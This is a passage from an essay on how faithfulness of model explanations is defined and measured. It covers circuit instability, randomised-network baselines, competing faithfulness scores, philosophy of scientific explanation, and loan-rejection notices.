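Changing the method had larger effects. In one Llama model with a billion parameters, one version of the search found a circuit of 28 connections for the greater-than task, and another found a circuit of 10. They shared only three connections, although all 10 could have been among the 28. The circuits disagreed with the full model on 19% and 20% of inputs, so this measure gave almost no reason to prefer either.

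Two versions of the search found circuits for indirect object identification that shared only one connection. But both circuits were poor explanations, disagreeing with the model on 69% of inputs, so the difference between them does not show that two good explanations exist.

A large overlap doesn't guarantee similar scores either. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) cites earlier work in which circuits that shared most of their connections differed in faithfulness. A few connections may account for most of the effect, but the Jaccard index counts every connection equally. For the same reason, Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that an unstable circuit may have a stable core.

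They suggest that researchers redraw their prompts at least 100 times and call a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 0.8, a threshold they describe as tentative. They also warn that instability doesn't prove a model has several equally good circuits, because small datasets and rough estimates can cause instability too.

### Noise or a different quantity?

Two scores for a circuit can disagree because at least one is a noisy measurement or because they measure different things, and more data helps only with noise.

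*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) estimated the noise in faithfulness scores by keeping each circuit fixed and redrawing the test prompts. Across the tasks it compared, a circuit's scores could typically differ by 5.6 percentage points, so a difference between 87% and 85% would mean little. The noise reached about 122 points in one case, where an empty circuit scored almost as well as the full model, so calculating the percentage meant dividing by a number close to zero.

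*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example with no noise. A system copies its input, 0 or 1, to two internal parts, A and B. It outputs 1 if either part holds 1, so the output always equals the input. Suppose someone claims that A is the whole circuit. If we set B to 0, A still gives the right output for both inputs, so the claim gets a perfect faithfulness score. But removing the supposed circuit by setting A to 0 doesn't change the output either, because B still holds the input.

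Both results are exact, but they differ because one shows that A is enough to produce the output, and the other shows that the system doesn't need A. Further interventions can separate the possible circuits. If we set B to 1, the system outputs 1 whatever the input, but an explanation that leaves B out predicts no change. Setting A to 1 likewise rules out the circuit containing only B, so only the circuit containing both parts passes every test.

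Larger networks may have the same kind of duplication. *Sparse Transformer* reports a circuit of up to 20 neurons for each of 16 prompts. On its own, the circuit kept at least 95% of the model's effect in 14 cases, but ablating it cut the probability of the target token to a fifth or less in only 11. For some prompts, other routes through the network seemed to support the same token.

This distinction also applies to the results of Méloux and colleagues. Redrawing the prompts changes only the sample, so the resulting differences are mostly sampling noise. The circuits also changed when they corrupted the inputs with random noise of different strengths. As they point out, this changes the question, because the parts of a network that respond to a large disturbance may not be the ones that respond to a small one. Those circuits would therefore not converge with any amount of data. Switching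 from one gradient estimate to another is a mixed case, since the estimates are meant to measure the same effects but have different systematic errors.

### Explaining a network that has learned nothing

A precise, repeatable score can still be no better than the score the same method would give where there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The scanner took so many measurements that some matched the emotions by chance, and the analysis had not corrected for this.

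Researchers can run a similar check on a neural network by giving it random settings and applying the same method. They repeat this with many randomised networks and count how many score at least as well as the trained one. If none of 20 does, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. They don't need to retrain anything, so the check can take fairly little compute.

The paper tried this on probes trained on BERT, an older language model. At every layer, the probes could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much more accurately than guessing, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes trained on 100 randomised copies of BERT. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the randomised copies.

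These probes detected real information. Words like "awful" reveal a lot about a review, and some of that information survives random processing. So the probes showed that the information was present, but not that training had taught the network to work it out. In another model, a probe could estimate the locations of places from the initial representations of their names alone. Random layers made this information harder to read, while trained layers made it slightly easier, which is better evidence that the model had learned something about geography.

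Researchers more often compare circuits with random parts of the same network. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit beat all 100. In *Sparse Transformer*, ablating 11 random neurons left the probability of the target token almost unchanged. Such comparisons show that the chosen parts matter more than arbitrary ones. But a search that picks the most influential connections would probably beat random sets in an untrained network too, so we also need to know how well the search does on an untrained network. Even a circuit that passes both checks may be only one of several that work, as with A and B.

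## What does it mean for an explanation to be faithful to a model?

Researchers report all these scores as measures of faithfulness, and the scores disagree partly because nobody has settled what faithfulness is. It is at least different from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to a reader, and from accuracy about the world. Suppose a lender's model rejects people for applying after midnight. An explanation that gives the hour as the reason is faithful, even if every reader finds it absurd and people who apply at night repay their loans as reliably as anyone else. An explanation that gives the applicants' debts as the reason would be false of this model, although it would be more plausible and debts may be a better guide to who will repay.

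Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. They say researchers often confuse this with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. For example, a program that learns from explanations written by people may produce convincing text, but nothing ensures that the text reflects what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when a judge relies on it to understand a prediction about reoffending.

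They also argue that we can't measure faithfulness by asking people how good an explanation is, because anyone who could judge that would already understand the model. Comparing the explanation with the reasons people would give is also flawed, because when a model makes a mistake, its actual reason may be one that no sensible person would offer.

An explanation can help users make better decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the model more when the highlights looked sensible, so they would make better decisions. But they would learn nothing from the highlights about how the model reached its answers.

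### What the tests take for granted

This definition depends on what a "reasoning process" is and how to compare two of them. Jacovi and Goldberg found no standard answer, so they identified three assumptions behind existing tests, without necessarily endorsing them.

The "model assumption" is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Researchers have used it to reject methods that give different explanations for two models whose predictions always match. But two programs can produce the same output for every input by different procedures, which in Pylyshyn's terms makes them weakly but not strongly equivalent. A method that described both programs correctly would therefore fail this test. A safer test rejects an explanation if its predictions differ from the model's, which requires only the half of the assumption that the same reasoning gives the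 same predictions.

According to the "prediction assumption", a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Researchers use this assumption to reject methods that explain nearly identical cases differently. But a lender's program might check only income for applicants under 25 and only debts for everyone else. If a 24-year-old and a 25-year-old had the same low income and the same large debts, the program could reject the first because of income and the second because of debts, so the correct explanations would be different.

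The "linearity assumption" is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each contributes independently. It justifies testing an explanation by erasing the words it marks as important and checking whether the decision changes. This test can mislead when either of two features is enough to produce the decision. If a program approves anyone with a high income or large savings, and an applicant has both, erasing only one of them doesn't change the decision.

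Even a failed test is therefore good evidence against an explanation only if the assumption behind the test holds for that model.

### Faithful enough

Jacovi and Goldberg thought researchers were spending too much effort finding counterexamples and declaring one method after another unfaithful. They argue that an explanation is an approximation, so it loses information and must depart from the model's reasoning on some inputs. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and ask for ways to tell when an explanation is faithful enough to be useful. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for answering questions, or for some kinds of input but not others.

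This argument equates leaving something out with getting something wrong. The claim that a lending model never reads an applicant's postcode leaves out nearly everything about the model, yet it can be strictly true. Vidal and colleagues built some single trees that were smaller than the forests they replaced but gave the same answer on every input. Strict faithfulness is therefore possible for limited claims, though perhaps not for an account of everything a large network does.

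Jacovi and Goldberg are also cautious about Rudin's advice to use models that are interpretable from the start, because someone still has to check that they are. For example, researchers treated attention patterns as a built-in explanation until later studies cast doubt on this.

### Predicting the model's decisions

A degree of faithfulness still has to be a degree of something, and there are at least three accounts of what that is. We can compare them on a lending model that works in thousands of pounds and has two parts, P and Q:

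P = income − 2 × debts + age

Q = age

The model approves an applicant if P is at least as large as Q. Age cancels out, so the decision always matches the rule "approve if debts are no more than half of income", although neither part of the model makes that comparison. For example, a 30-year-old with an income of 40 and debts of 25 has P = 20 and Q = 30, so the model rejects her, which matches the rule.

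On the behavioural account, a faithful explanation predicts what the model does. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega define faithfulness in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) as how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. One of their examples is the notice that US lenders must send to applicants they reject, listing the "principal reasons" for the decision.

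If our lender's notice gives the reason as "your debts are more than half your income", it passes easily. The rule is right about this applicant, and it is also right about what would happen if her application changed. With debts of 20, both P and Q would be 30, and the model would approve her. The rule would also do well in "forward simulation", a test in which people see an input and an explanation and try to predict the model's decision. (People take part in this test, but they make predictions instead of rating the explanation.)

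Matching a model on one input is too easy, so a test of faithfulness has to include the model's behaviour on changed inputs. Researchers can change inputs in several ways. One test, sufficiency, keeps only the features that the explanation names and checks whether those features still support the model's decision. Another, comprehensiveness, removes those features and checks whether support for the decision falls. Shanklin and colleagues show that the two tests can rank two explanations in opposite orders, and conclude that the requirement of faithfulness is incompletely specified.

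### Matching the model's parts

The mechanistic account requires more than correct predictions. Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, argue that a model of the brain explains a phenomenon, instead of just redescribing it, only if elements of the model plausibly map onto elements of the mechanism.

One of their cases is a model of how people move both hands. If someone wags both index fingers from side to side in parallel, like windscreen wipers, and speeds up, the fingers suddenly switch to moving in mirror image. The Haken–Kelso–Bunz model describes this with an equation for φ, the difference in phase between the fingers:

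dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

Moving the fingers in parallel (φ = π) is stable only while b/a is above ¼, and this ratio falls as the fingers speed up. The equation predicts the switch, but a, b and φ do not stand for neurons, muscles or anything else that produces the movement. Kaplan and Craver therefore argue that the equation describes the switch without explaining it.

Their requirement is about brains, but we can also apply it to trained models, and causal abstraction is one way to test whether an explanation meets it. Suppose we read the lending rule as a procedure that subtracts twice the debts from income and checks whether the result is negative. Neither P nor Q holds that result. This matters to an engineer who wants to change the model. If she removes Q by setting it to 0, the model approves anyone whose P is at least 0, and age starts to affect decisions, which she could not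 have predicted from the rule. With an income of 40, a 30-year-old could then have debts of up to 35 and a 60-year-old debts of up to 50.

Someone could reply that the two parts jointly encode P − Q, which is the quantity in the rule. A linear mapping of the kind described earlier would recover it, and the rule would pass. So whether the mechanistic account passes depends on which mappings we allow, and the word "plausible" doesn't settle that.

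Philosophers also disagree about how much detail an explanation needs. *Modeling and the autonomy of psychology* (2014) argues that a psychological model can be complete without mapping onto neurons, provided it accurately describes how the mind is organised. *Minimal models and canonical neural computations* (2014) uses computational neuroscience to challenge the requirement for such a mapping. Many brain areas seem to divide a neuron's response by the combined activity of its neighbours, but they may not all use the same biological mechanism to do it. An explanation of why this calculation is useful can apply to all of them.

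A description of how the mind is organised can predict behaviour perfectly and still be wrong, so these objections don't bring us back to the behavioural account. They are mostly objections to asking for too much biological detail, which the mapping requirement may not need. Craver denies that more detail always makes an explanation better, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*. In *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, Cao et al. (2021) argue that some artificial neural networks are good mechanistic models of the brain if the mapping is suitably abstract.

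### What readers take an explanation to claim

Even an explanation that describes the model's steps correctly can mislead people about what those steps are for. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call the usual requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete" for this reason. Their main example is a program in which a selector picks out some of the words in a text and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone. Researchers had accepted the selected words as a faithful explanation because the predictor provably received no other words.

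But the selector might make the decision itself and encode it in its choice of highlights. For example, it could highlight words near the start of positive reviews and near the end of negative ones, and the predictor could use the positions and ignore the words. To test whether this was possible, Jacovi and Goldberg trained another program to predict decisions from the positions of the highlights. For film reviews, it was right 69% of the time with one type of model and 54% with another, compared with 50% for guessing. For news stories in four categories, it was right 35% to 42% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. As they acknowledge, this doesn't prove that the predictors used the positions. Reviewers may tend to put praise and complaints in different places. But the usual definition of faithfulness doesn't rule out this kind of encoding.

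The selected words can also conceal the reason for a decision without any code. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a review that calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but disappointingly short. The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, so it classifies this one as negative and passes only the word "disappointed" to the predictor, which returns "negative". "Disappointed" was the predictor's only input, but changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would have changed the decision.

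Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people read intentions into an explanation as well as causes. Someone who sees highlighted words may think that the program summarised the text before deciding, or that it decided first and then picked out evidence. An explanation is "human-aligned" if the model behaves as people infer from the explanation. The two-stage program doesn't guarantee that either reading is correct, because the selector may already have made the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg propose that the predictor first decide from the full text, and that the selector then find words that, on their own, lead the same predictor to the same decision. Readers can then correctly treat the highlighted words as evidence for the decision, though not as everything that influenced it.

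On this claim-relative account, an explanation must be true as its readers understand it, so whether the lender's notice is faithful depends on who reads it. The rejected applicant may take it to mean that the model would approve her if she cut her debts to 20, and that her age made no difference to the outcome, both of which are true. But a regulator might conclude that the program never uses age, which is false because both P and Q contain it.

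After we know what a reader takes the notice to claim, we still have to check whether the claim is true. We can test the applicant's readings by changing applications, but to test the regulator's reading we have to look inside the program. The claim-relative account therefore needs the other two accounts. It also doesn't tell us whose reading should count when readers disagree, and it could make faithfulness too easy to achieve, because a reader who expects nothing from a notice can't be misled by it. Jacovi and Goldberg list claims that people might read into a highlight, but we would need experiments to find out which ones people do read into it.

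### A perfect model and a perfect explanation

None of the three accounts requires a faithful explanation to be true of anything outside the model. The lending rule can predict every decision without showing why people fail to repay loans. Scientists often want more, as when they train a model to predict a disease and hope that an explanation of the model will also show how the disease works.

In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that this step fails even if the model always predicts correctly and the explanation is completely faithful. Scientists check a model's reliability by comparing its predictions with what happens, and an explanation's faithfulness by comparing it with the model. Neither check involves comparing how the model works with how the disease works.

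In one real case, networks learned to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. They relied partly on the markers that label the left or right side of the body, because the images of infected and uninfected people came from different sources. Swapping these markers between images changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. A faithful explanation would report this reliance, but a reader would need some knowledge of medicine to see that a marker is not a sign of disease. The networks lost about half their performance when researchers tested them on images from new hospitals.

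Testing on more patients can't expose a misleading feature that always accompanies the disease. Suppose every hospital positions sick patients differently from healthy ones. A model that relies on position and one that relies on the lungs would then make the same predictions for every available patient. A sick patient in a healthy patient's position would distinguish the two models, but researchers would have to create that case on purpose, which requires already knowing something about the disease.

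Finally, Oh and Jin imagine two models that match the phenomenon on every possible input, but only one has the same internal structure as the phenomenon. Suppose a cell responds to the sum of three signals, a, b and c, and combines a and b before adding c. One model computes (a + b) + c and the other computes a + (b + c). Both predict the cell's response perfectly, and we could give a completely faithful description of each, but only the description of the first model would also be true of the cell. A scientist who happened to have that model would be right about the cell by luck, because the other model would have passed the same checks.

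One reply is to allow only models that share the phenomenon's known structure. Oh and Jin answer that the structure then comes from the scientist's assumptions, not the model. The same problem arises at any level of detail the assumptions don't specify.

Some philosophers argue that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories weren't at least approximately true. In *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?*, Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel (2024) extend this argument to systems such as AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They conclude that such systems may succeed because they accurately represent important aspects of their targets.

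A model's predictive success can be evidence that it shares the phenomenon's structure, but it doesn't prove it. Suppose 10% of the models a scientist might train share the structure and predict perfectly, and 10% of the others also predict perfectly. A model that predicts perfectly then has a 53% chance of sharing the structure, up from 10% before anyone tested it. If half of the others predict perfectly, the chance is only 18%. So we need to know how often models with the wrong structure predict perfectly, and we can't learn that from the model's predictions or from a faithful explanation of it.

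### Showing how something might work

Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that a model can help us understand the world even if its workings are largely hidden. She starts with Thomas Schelling's simple model of segregation. Two kinds of coin on a checkerboard represent people of different races, and a coin moves to an empty square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. The board ends up segregated, although each coin needs only 30% of its neighbours to be of its own kind.

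This is a "how-possibly" explanation, because it shows that mild preferences could produce segregation. It doesn't show that they did so in any real city, which would take a "how-actually" explanation. Researchers didn't find evidence that such preferences are an actual cause until many years later, and that evidence was limited. Sullivan calls a lack of evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon "link uncertainty". She thinks this limits our understanding more than the model's opacity does.

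She compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque. One identifies melanoma in pictures of moles. Doctors know much about how melanoma looks, so the network can help explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy. Another, called deep patient, predicts many diseases from medical records, but there is less evidence about why the patterns it uses are associated with those diseases. It did badly on diabetes without complications, perhaps because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups. This suggests that the network was partly tracking doctors' decisions to order tests.

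The network with the weakest link to the phenomenon it models predicts people's sexual orientation from pictures on dating sites. Given five pictures of each person, it correctly identified which of two people was gay 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence sexual orientation. Sullivan objects that many of the features it tracked, such as grooming, were cultural and had nothing to do with those hormones.

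In *Do ML models represent their targets?*, Sullivan adds that a model doesn't have to resemble a phenomenon to represent it. A photograph with inverted colours is as informative as an ordinary one to someone who knows how to convert it. Similarly, a network might support true claims about a disease if we knew how to translate facts about the network into facts about the disease. But she accepts that we may not know the right translation. *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* objects that people who use ordinary networks don't do the interpretive work that would make the networks representations. It suggests that building theory into a network's design could help, though Oh and Jin would say the theory then supplies the structure.

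Sullivan agrees with Oh and Jin that a network can predict well without working as the phenomenon does. To show how the phenomenon works, both sides want evidence from outside the network, such as experiments or established theory, because looking more closely inside it isn't enough. They also agree that networks can suggest hypotheses, but Oh and Jin are stricter about what counts as a possible explanation. Sullivan says that the network Deep Patient can explain how it is possible to predict schizophrenia from medical records, because it does so. Oh and Jin would not count a feature the network uses as even a candidate explanation of the disease unless it fits existing theory, agrees with evidence from systems that scientists understand better, or can be tested. Sullivan's example doesn't conflict with that requirement, because medical records can contain enough information to predict schizophrenia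 without indicating what causes it.

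## How should the standard for an explanation be chosen?

Predicting schizophrenia and finding its cause are different uses of a model, which suggests that an explanation's use should determine the standard it has to meet. A theorem shows that the use does determine the standard in some cases. But people who can choose the standard can also choose one that their favourite explanation will meet.

### The question decides what has to match

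In *The Scientific Image*, van Fraassen treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and notes that the same words can express different questions depending on what we contrast the fact with. When the commuter asks why her bus was late, she may want to know why it was late today instead of on time. The answer then has to be right about today, and about what would have happened today with less rain or less traffic. If she wants to know why the bus is late on 30 mornings in 100 rather than 10, the answer only has to get the frequency right. If she wants to know why the late mornings come in runs, it has to get their order right. We can therefore often use the contrast to decide whether to test for pointwise, distributional or trajectory-level agreement.

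For van Fraassen, a why-question also determines which kinds of fact are relevant. A mechanic who asks why the bus broke down wants to know about the engine, while the company's lawyer may want to know who skipped the inspection.

Scientists who build models make similar choices. Weisberg's *Simulation and Similarity* (2013) calls their standards "fidelity criteria" and distinguishes two kinds. Dynamic criteria specify how close the model's output must be to what really happens, and representational criteria specify how well its structure must match that of the system being modeled.

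In *Validating Idealized Models*, Weisberg applies this approach to the beech forests that once covered much of central Europe, which were a patchwork of trees of different ages and species. A simple model by the ecologist Christian Wissel divides a forest into squares, each of which passes from open ground to birch, then mixed forest, then mature beech. When an old beech falls, the sun can kill its neighbour to the north, and this is enough to turn a random arrangement into patches. For a how-possibly explanation, the model only needs to produce patches by some mechanism. If ecologists want to know the main cause in real forests, the sun must also have this effect there, and the effect must be large. Wissel's model has no wind, so it can't be used to study storms. A later model called BEFORE adds tree height and storms, and predicts that a forest takes about 100 years to recover from an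 extreme storm.

Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, calls a model adequate for a purpose, in a given type of use, if people who use it in that way are very likely to achieve the purpose. Adequacy therefore depends on the users, their methods and their circumstances as well as on the target. For example, a set of equations can be very accurate but too complicated for readers to find the explanation in it.

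One of Parker's cases is a model for comparing water policies in the Rhine delta up to the end of this century. The researchers checked whether it correctly placed water levels in certain lakes above or below the threshold for serious damage. They also needed it to run fast enough to try many policies within a five-year programme. An overall measure of fit would not have tested either requirement. *What is an Adequate Model?* (Weil, 1983) had already criticised judging every model by the correlation between simulated and historical values, regardless of the model's purpose.

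### A theorem about planning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. It can save time by trying out plans in a model of its environment. A plan's return is its total reward, with later rewards usually counting for less. Earlier researchers had proved that a model that gives the right average return for every plan from every starting state is good enough to find the plan with the highest average return, even if it is wrong about everything else. Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand (2023), in *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether such a model is also good enough for someone who cares about risk.

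In a version of their example, a program has two actions. Action a always gives a reward of 0. Action b gives 1 or −1 at random at every step, and each reward counts half as much as the one before it, so the total return from always choosing b is equally likely to be anywhere between −2 and 2. A model in which both actions always give 0 has the right average return, 0, for every plan. But suppose the program is meant to maximize its average return over the worst 10% of outcomes. In reality, that average is 0 for always choosing a and −1.8 for always choosing b, while in the model it is 0 for both. A program that relies on the model could therefore choose b, because the model doesn't show that b is riskier.

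Kastner and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If a way of ranking plans gives correct results in every model that has the right averages, it must rank plans by their averages alone. They also prove that a model with the right distribution of returns for every plan and starting state is good enough for any measure of risk, because risk measures depend only on that distribution.

A model that matches the full distribution is enough for every user, but some users need less. A planner who subtracts a penalty for variance from the average return only needs a model with the right averages and variances. In general, if a risk measure is a weighted sum of certain statistics, a model only has to match those statistics.

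Matching whole distributions isn't practical, so in their experiments Kastner and colleagues matched only the average return and the average squared return. In three small environments, plans made with this model did better in the worst half of outcomes than plans made with a model that matched only the average return. The theorem doesn't guarantee this improvement, because the average over the worst half isn't a weighted sum of the two matched statistics. The result is therefore evidence only about those environments.

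"Any measure of risk" here covers only measures that depend on the total return. A model can have the right distribution of totals and still predict a gain followed by a loss when the loss comes first. A trader who would go bankrupt after an early loss also needs the model to get the order right.

### Three scores with three winners

The planning theorem works because the planner has already stated a purpose precisely enough to calculate with. People who test explanations of trained models often haven't, and Shanklin and colleagues show what can result by comparing three published scores for explanations that give each input feature a weight. Two of the scores are sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the tests described earlier. Here s(x) is the model's score for the output being explained, such as the probability of the class it chose for input x, and R is the set of features the explanation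 ranks highest.

- Infidelity = average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])², where φ is the list of weights and I is a change to the input. It measures how badly the weights predict the effect of such changes, so lower is better.
- Sufficiency = s(x) − s(only R). Lower is better.
- Comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R). Higher is better.

In their example, the input has four features and the model gives it a score of 20. Removing only feature 1 lowers the score by 12, removing only feature 2 lowers it by 3, removing only feature 3 lowers it by 2, and removing only feature 4 lowers it by 1. The score is 1 when only features 1 and 2 remain, 7 with only 2 and 3, 6 with only 3 and 4, and 5 with only 1 and 4. They calculate infidelity by removing one feature at a time. For the other measures, R is the top two features.

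| Explanation | Weights for features 1 to 4 | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Explanation A does perfectly on infidelity because its weights exactly equal the drops in score from removing each feature alone. But it comes last on the other two measures. Feature 1 matters mostly in combination with features 3 and 4, so keeping features 1 and 2 without 3 and 4 leaves a score of only 1.

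### What a score leaves to be decided

Shanklin and colleagues break down scores like these into three choices. An evaluator chooses the comparisons (which changed inputs to try), the assessment (what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour) and the aggregation (how to combine the results). They write this as

Faith(e; x, s) = 𝒜 over ω ~ ν of ℓ(ω; s),

where e is the explanation, ν is the distribution of comparisons ω, ℓ is the assessment and 𝒜 is the aggregation. For infidelity in the example, the comparisons remove one feature each, the assessment is minus the squared error of the prediction, and the aggregation is the average. For comprehensiveness, there is only one comparison, so there is nothing to average.

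They rewrote eight published scores in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. This makes it easier to see how the scores differ. For example, one score for explanations of image classifiers is calculated by removing the top-ranked region, then the top two, and so on, and averaging the falls in the model's output. It differs from comprehensiveness only in its comparisons. Another counts changes in the model's output in either direction, while comprehensiveness counts only falls.

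The comparisons correspond to the domain of a validity criterion, and the assessment and aggregation correspond to the kind of agreement. The formula doesn't include a tolerance, so we can use it to rank explanations but not to decide whether the best one is good enough.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the scores disagree because the requirement of faithfulness is incomplete. Everyone agrees that an explanation must be accurate about the model's behaviour, but a list of features could mean that the output depends on them, which comprehensiveness tests, or that they are enough to produce it, which sufficiency tests. We can't tell from the list alone which is meant, so we have to look at what people use it for. On this view, the scores measure different quantities, and researchers who use different scores can still agree on what faithfulness is.

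This seems right about the eight scores, but the shared standard results partly from how Shanklin and colleagues set up their framework. It covers only tests that compare the model's scores on different inputs, which excludes tests that change something inside the model. People who hold the behavioural and mechanistic accounts of faithfulness do disagree about what faithfulness is. Shanklin and colleagues accept that rival accounts are possible and limit their conclusion to explanations made of feature weights or selected features.

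### The reasons for a refused loan

To complete the requirement, they look for three kinds of reasons. Explanatory reasons come from the question the explanation answers, institutional reasons come from the rules about what the explanation must disclose, and normative reasons come from the purposes of that disclosure. They apply all three to the US lenders' notices.

Under the official interpretation of the regulation, the "principal reasons" in the notice must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered, and the lender can't leave out any principal reason. But the lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and can choose its own method for selecting the reasons. Congress required these notices to discourage discrimination by making lenders explain themselves, and to help applicants learn where they fell short or correct mistakes in their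 records.

Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for writing the notices. It compares the applicant with an approved "reference" applicant, divides the difference between their scores among factors such as credit history, and names the factors with the largest shares.

The choice of reference can change the reasons given for a decision. Suppose a lender gives one point for each $1,000 of income and three points for each year of credit history, and rejects an applicant with an income of $30,000 and a two-year history. Compared with someone who barely qualifies, with $32,000 and six years, she is 2 points short on income and 12 short on history. Compared with a much stronger applicant, with $60,000 and seven years, she is 30 points short on income and 15 short on history. The main reason for her rejection is her credit history in the first comparison and her income in the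 second.

All three kinds of reasons favour comparing her with someone who barely qualifies. The notice explains why the lender refused her instead of approving her, and she can learn from the comparison what she needed to qualify. One of the two example methods in the official interpretation also uses applicants at or just above the passing score, though the law doesn't require this, since the other method uses the average of all applicants. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, although the researchers' own illustration used a strong applicant, at the 75th percentile on every measure.

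Deciding what to do is harder when factors act together. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 to the applicant's risk score only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent applications for credit add 2.5, regardless of the other factors. Like SHAP, the procedure switches the factors one at a time from the reference applicant's values to the real applicant's, and averages each factor's effect over every possible order. Whichever of the two interacting factors switches later adds the whole 4. Each is later in half of the orders, so each gets 2. A notice that gives two reasons therefore names late payments (3) and recent applications (2.5).

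But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the risk score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice would. If the lender's figure for credit use was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone is not clearly better. The notice would list credit history and credit use, but correcting both would lower the score by only 4, compared with 5.5 for the two factors in the original notice. The best pair to correct is late payments and either credit use or credit history, which would lower the score by 7. Ranking by individual effects can also miss both factors when either is enough for a penalty, just as erasing one feature at a time can.

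The law therefore requires the reasons to be factors the model actually used, but it doesn't specify which factors are "principal" when their effects combine. Since the lender doesn't have to state in the notice how a factor counted, an applicant can't tell how the lender divided up the 4. Shanklin and colleagues don't settle this either, but they conclude that anyone who uses the procedure has to explain why dividing up joint effects should take priority over pointing applicants to the most useful corrections.

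### Choosing a standard to suit the answer

The main objection to letting the use decide is that a lender with this much freedom could try several methods and keep the one that gives the least embarrassing reasons. In the table of three scores, anyone who prefers A, B or C can find a published score that ranks it first. Weisberg points out that every model is similar to every target in some respect. In 1987, Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon made a related objection to van Fraassen, arguing that if nothing limits which facts count as relevant to a why-question, almost any true statement can explain any other.

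Parker's definition answers part of this objection. Once we specify the purpose, the users and the circumstances, whether people are likely to succeed is a matter of fact. The program that chose action b would have the same bad outcomes whatever standard its designers preferred.

But people still choose the purpose. If it is unclear whether a model is adequate for one purpose, Parker suggests looking for evidence that it is adequate for an easier one. For example, climate models may not be good enough to predict warming within a stated margin, but they may be good enough to show what could happen. Switching to an easier purpose is reasonable if the scientists also weaken their claim. It is misleading if they keep the stronger claim, as when someone matches how often a bus is late and then claims to explain why it was late on Tuesday.

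Choosing a standard after seeing the results is sometimes legitimate, though. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* describes how climate scientists dealt with CMIP6, a recent generation of climate models. Giving every model equal weight would have produced much higher estimates of warming than decades of earlier research had. They evaluated the models further, then excluded some or gave them less weight when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables.

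Researchers who exclude some climate models could be suspected of removing the ones whose answers they disliked. One way to check is to see whether those models also fail a test that doesn't depend on their forecasts. In 2020, Katarzyna Tokarska and colleagues found that the models that predicted the most warming also tended to overestimate the warming of recent decades. That is a reason to distrust their estimates of future warming, regardless of whether those estimates are alarming or reassuring.

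### Do the safeguards work?

One reply to the objection is to fix the standard in advance. Some engineers do this when they test parts of a simulation. They use the simulation's purpose to decide how close a result must be to the observed value, and only then run the test. This stops people from trying standards until one gives the answer they want. If a wrong explanation has a 5% chance of passing each of 14 independent tests, it has a 51% chance of passing at least one.

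However, someone who fixes the standard early can still choose an easy one. Fixing it early can also be a mistake when nobody yet knows what matters. The developers of BEFORE didn't know which mechanisms caused the patches in beech forests, and they used the model partly to find out. Researchers in that position need to be able to revise their standard, but they should then test the explanation on cases that didn't influence the revision.

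A better safeguard against easy standards is to check that a wrong explanation would fail. If wrong explanations usually pass too, passing is only weak evidence that an explanation is right. Similarly, perfect predictions are weak evidence that a model has the right structure if many models with the wrong structure also make them. Comparisons with untrained networks are one version of this check.

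Passing a test that was fixed in advance can still be weak evidence if rival explanations would pass it too. The developers of BEFORE required it to produce patches without building them into its rules, and it did. But Wissel's model, which has no storms, also produces patches, so the patches alone can't show which model has the right causes. Weisberg describes a more useful test, from a study of herdsmen in Cameroon who negotiate with farmers for grazing land. One theory was that the herdsmen consider only the cost, and the other was that they also remember who agreed and who refused in the past. Real herdsmen keep up relationships across many villages, and only simulations based on the second theory reproduced this.

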